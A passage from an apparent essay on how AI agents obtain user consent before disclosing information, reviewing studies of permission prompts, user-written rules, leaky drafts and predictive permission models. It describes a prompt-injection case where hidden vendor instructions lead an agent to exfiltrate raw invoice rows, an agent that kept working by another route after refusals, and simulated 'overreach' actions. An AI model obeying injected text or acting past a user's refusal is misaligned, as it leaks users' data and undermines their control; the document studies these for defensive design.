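Programmers who use coding agents already deal with many such requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In that group, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another had stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

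These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. That overall rate can't show whether users refuse the right requests, which is what matters. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93 of them.

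About 77 percent of the survey's respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the system, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous, but a reply to a Marketplace buyer doesn't look dangerous, even when it contains a home address.

Refusals can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who refuses a disclosure will usually mean the broader refusal. If a seller refuses to let an agent send a buyer the street address and the agent sends a map link instead, it has still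 disclosed the location.

### Rules that say "ask"

Users could reduce the interruptions by writing rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 American adults who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks.

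One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 decided on only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, because a language model had already approved the other eight. The remaining 35 began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules might have been expected to do best, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they had to decide on. This table shows how often each group said yes:

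| Action outside the user's tasks | Decided every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| All seven cases of overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

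The last column exaggerates the difference, because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the request. But seventeen rule-writers approved the request to read their private messages and two had allowed it in advance, so the assistant read the messages of 19 out of 35 people (54 percent), still well above the 35 percent in the group that decided every action. Across all seven actions, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than that group.

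Yan could not determine why. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so feeling in control was no guide to how much the assistant got away with. (Some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.)

Not every one of these approvals was a failure of consent, since a user may properly agree to something they hadn't asked for. A good human assistant might well offer to call the airport. The participants also had no real bank account or messages to protect, so the simulation can't show which approvals they would have regretted. The public post, the clearest disclosure among the seven actions, got the fewest approvals in every group.

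Choosing "ask" was also reasonable given the available rules. "Sending or publishing information" covers both a reply to a colleague and a public announcement, and few people would want the same answer for both. Every action involving private information that day was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the participants wanted. They couldn't have known this beforehand, so 23 of the 35 chose "ask", which kept their right to decide but left the decision itself for later.

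### Approving a draft that contains too much

People can miss what a message gives away even when the whole message is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 300 participants one of six situations, such as answering a mother's question about work or updating colleagues on one's life. Participants wrote a message, read one written by an agent, and said which they preferred or that both were good. The researchers then mentioned privacy for the first time, listing the sensitive facts in the agent's draft and asking how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

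Participants were much more willing to approve a harmful disclosure than to write one. On average, their own drafts included 15.7 percent of the facts they later rated as harmful. After they chose between their own draft and the agent's, the figure was 38.4 percent if the agent's draft is counted only for people who preferred it, and 55.0 percent if it is also counted for people who liked both.

Only 28.3 percent of participants preferred their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 20 percent also kept their own, but mostly for other reasons, such as wanting a message that sounded like them. They avoided the leak by luck, and might have accepted an agent's draft that imitated their style better. A further 21.3 percent accepted the agent's draft but later recognised that it disclosed something harmful. Many of them had liked the draft's detail, which was the source of the harmful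 disclosure.

The drafts came from models that are now old, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked drafts that leaked every sensitive fact, so the experiment doesn't measure how often current agents leak. The facts may also have seemed more harmful because researchers listed them. But a prompt could have some of the same effect by listing the facts for the user before the message goes out. "This tells your colleagues that you are in financial difficulty" is harder to overlook than the same fact in the third sentence of a friendly update.

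Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents should follow people's informed preferences, meaning what people want once they have considered who would learn what, and not just their on-the-spot choices. This is a sensible design aim, but an informed preference that the user hasn't expressed is not consent, so the agent has to inform the user and then get an answer.

The user's answer may depend on the disclosure's exact wording. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote nine versions of each disclosure, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. In a scenario about a survivor of partner violence, the vaguest version said that a friend was settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing one named her, the park where she jogged each morning and the support group she had attended.

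Each of the 169 participants judged about ten of the 61 scenarios, giving 1,681 sets of answers. In 72 percent of the sets, they accepted some of the nine versions and rejected others. They rejected all nine in 13 percent and accepted all nine in 15 percent. A question like "Tell Sam how Emily is doing?" would therefore be too coarse in most cases. The user needs to see the wording and be able to remove parts of it, because a yes or no may block a harmless sentence or allow a dangerous one.

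Some participants imagined that a person was sending the message, and others imagined that an AI agent was. The agent made no clear difference to how much participants accepted overall, but it made them warier of identifying details. Participants who imagined being the sender also agreed with each other less when an agent sent the message than when a person did, with average agreement scores of 0.31 and 0.43 (1 would be complete agreement). Lower agreement makes it harder for a developer to choose one default that suits most users.

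Guo and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine being the data subject, the person discussed. When the information was about somebody else, recipients were less bothered by identifying details than senders or data subjects were. Recipients have the least to lose, so their comfort with a message is poor evidence that the person it describes would accept it.

### Harm that the request doesn't show

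A user who reads the agent's request carefully may still see nothing wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the filename is unremarkable. The problem is the source of the file's contents, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

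This can happen without an attacker. An agent might compile a "weekly summary" for a manager from a calendar that mentions job interviews, and then ask the user whether to send the summary.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which would have broken a limit the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The simplest briefly described the action, the second added its exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the new design, contained the same facts as the log but put one sentence about their combined effect above the buttons. In the invoice case, volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and had to judge for themselves whether that was allowed.

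| What the prompt showed | Approved requests that broke the limits | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When the combined effect was also stated, unsafe approvals fell by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this may be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The new design also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 under both the log and the new design.

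To write such a sentence, the software has to track what went into each file. In a separate test without volunteers, the researchers' monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations. When they also let it block suspicious actions without asking anybody, one agent carried out 6 forbidden actions in 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of harmless tasks it finished fell only from 104 to 100. This was better than any of the prompts achieved, though the two tests used different cases. If the user has already ruled something out, software should usually enforce the rule rather than ask the user to waive it.

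For Usman's visit, a statement of the combined effect might have read, "This reply gives Usman your street address. You have not accepted his offer." Robb most needed to see the second sentence, which covers something outside the reply.

### Predicting the answer

If people often answer badly, or don't want to be asked, an agent could predict what they would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues had 205 Americans train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a dating app. Participants could choose to always share, share this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share.

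The researchers then built a model to predict these decisions. A language model reads some of the user's earlier choices, along with facts such as age and attitude to privacy. It also receives suggestions based on what similar people chose, using a method that online shops use to recommend products. The combined model was right 85.1 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent of the time when limited to the cases in which it was most confident.

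The test data contained 5,244 decisions to allow sharing and 2,319 to refuse it. In 1,000 similar decisions, the user would allow about 693 and refuse 307. The model wrongly allowed 15.2 percent of the sharing that users had refused and wrongly refused 14.8 percent of what they had allowed, which gives these results:

| | User would allow | User would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model allows | 590 | 47 |
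| Model refuses | 103 | 260 |

The agent would share data 637 times, about one time in 14 against the user's wishes. The result could be worse with more sensitive requests. If the user would refuse 700 of the 1,000 requests, the same error rates would produce about 106 unwanted disclosures.

The 94.4 percent accuracy applies to only 25.9 percent of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would decide 259, get 14 or 15 of those wrong and leave the other 741 to the user. This would save about a quarter of the interruptions, which is useful but far from automatic consent. Across all requests, the model was right only 63.6 percent of the time about employment details and 59.1 percent about payment details, which are among the data people care about most. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals.

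The test also left out "ask me next time" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8 percent of requests and "never" for 10.7 percent, so more than half of their answers applied to one occasion only. The accuracy figures therefore cover only requests for which participants had made a lasting choice. For the other requests, a correct prediction would be that the user wants the agent to ask.

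Even a correct prediction is not consent. A person who would have agreed to something has still not agreed to it, as with the price of Robb's keyboard. If the user has not authorised the predictor, the 590 correct decisions to share are disclosures without permission, even though the user does not mind them.

If the user knowingly hands these decisions to the model, however, the handover is an act of consent, and what it covers depends on the terms the user set. A user who says, "Decide for me, and I accept that you'll sometimes be wrong," has probably permitted the 47 unwanted disclosures, much as a donor who lets a committee choose the studies may have permitted one she dislikes, but a user who says, "Share whatever I'd be happy to share," has not. The company should also tell users the error rate before the handover, because it knows the figure and can expect them to care about it.

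A predictor may also learn the wrong thing from its user. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. Suppose someone has approved 50 requests without reading them. A model that predicts a 51st approval will very likely be right, but it will have learned almost nothing about what the user wants other people to know.

### Naming the recipient, the trigger and the content

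Some disclosures can't wait for the user to answer a prompt. A user about to board a plane might tell an agent, "If I'm going to land more than an hour late, text my sister the new arrival time." That permission specifies the recipient, the trigger and the content of the message. When giving it, the user already knows nearly everything a runtime prompt would have shown, and the agent can act on it while the user is unreachable during the flight.

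ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult user nominate another adult, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) dates the feature to 7 May and says it extends alerts that were previously available only for linked teenage accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says each account can have only one contact and warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

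OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that stays off unless the nominated person accepts an invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a possible serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and if they also see a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* reports that this message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and leaves out chat details and transcripts. The user can change or remove the contact, and the contact can withdraw.

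A user who tells an agent, "Let my family know if you're worried about me," leaves open which relative it should tell, how worried it must be and how much it may reveal. The Trusted Contact feature specifies the recipient and nearly all of the content. It also gives the recipient a say, which few permissions do.

OpenAI says the feature warns the user at the critical moment but does not ask for approval. That seems right for this purpose, because someone in a crisis may refuse help they wanted when they set up the feature. This argument for not asking is much weaker in a keyboard sale, where the seller is fully able to decide.

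Even a permission this narrow leaves room for mistakes. "Serious" is a matter of judgement, and a mistaken alert still tells a mother that her son has been talking about self-harm. The user's relationship with the contact may also change. Someone who chose their husband in May may be estranged from him by November, and the permission would still name him, so an occasional reminder of who the contact is would be worthwhile.

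The greater difficulty is that people can write narrow permissions only for situations they foresee. Nobody will write one for each of the 1,500 combinations of route, recipient and fact that a single well-connected agent might have. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same person, software could propose a rule for that person and keep asking about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the rule, so this would be advance consent and not a prediction of what the user would allow. The proposed rule should state what the messages may contain, since a user who is tired of prompts will be tempted to accept any rule that stops them.

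### Whether approvals mean more than accepted terms

A sceptic could say that runtime approval replaces one long document that people don't read with many short prompts that they don't read either. If people click "Send" just to dismiss the prompt, the click is no better evidence of what they want than accepting a licence agreement.

When almost nobody reads a clause, accepting the terms is almost no evidence of willingness to agree to it. The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that approving a prompt is better evidence, though still weak, and that the prompt's design makes a considerable difference. With the short description, volunteers approved 91.7 percent of harmless requests and 55.0 percent of those that broke the user's limits, so they were about 1.7 times as likely to approve a harmless request. When the screen showed the combined effect, they were about 3.5 times as likely.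 Approvals may be weaker evidence in daily life, because bad requests are rarer than they were in the experiment and people have less reason to look for them.

The same figures show why an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Answering 1,000 requests at 33 seconds each would take the user about nine hours. If ten of the requests broke the user's limits, the user would still approve two or three of those and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Asking about only the 50 most sensitive would take less than half an hour.

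It is less certain that people would answer those 50 more carefully. The programmers reported looking harder at risky and unexpected requests, which suggests that they would. But in Yan's study, seeing fewer requests did not make people stricter. Those who saw ten approved 46.1 percent of the overreach, compared with 40.3 percent for those who saw all 18. However, participants spent only about 11 minutes on the study, so it may not capture the tiredness that programmers describe, which builds up over weeks. Selective asking saves time, but nobody has shown that it keeps people attentive.

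Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent that handles websites' consent requests. It would make routine choices using a profile of the user and refer only uncertain or risky ones to the user, explaining what is unclear and why it matters. The user could review and override its decisions. The proposal is short and reports no experiment. Freiberger recognises that European law may prevent this approach because it requires consent to be specific, and would therefore present the agent as an aid to the user's decisions, not as a legal representative. The profile would itself be sensitive, so it should stay on the user's device.

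An agent that sends messages could combine two tests to decide what to ask the user about. The first is whether the fact is sensitive, as a home address is. The second is whether the disclosure is unusual for this user, for instance because the recipient is new or the fact comes from an account unrelated to the task. Software can often detect a new recipient without subtle judgement. Either test would have stopped the message to Usman, and neither would have interrupted Robb with a question about whether the keyboard was still available.

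Suppose a seller has told the agent to stop asking before it shares an address that regular customers already have. If a friend then goes into hiding at that address, both tests can fail.
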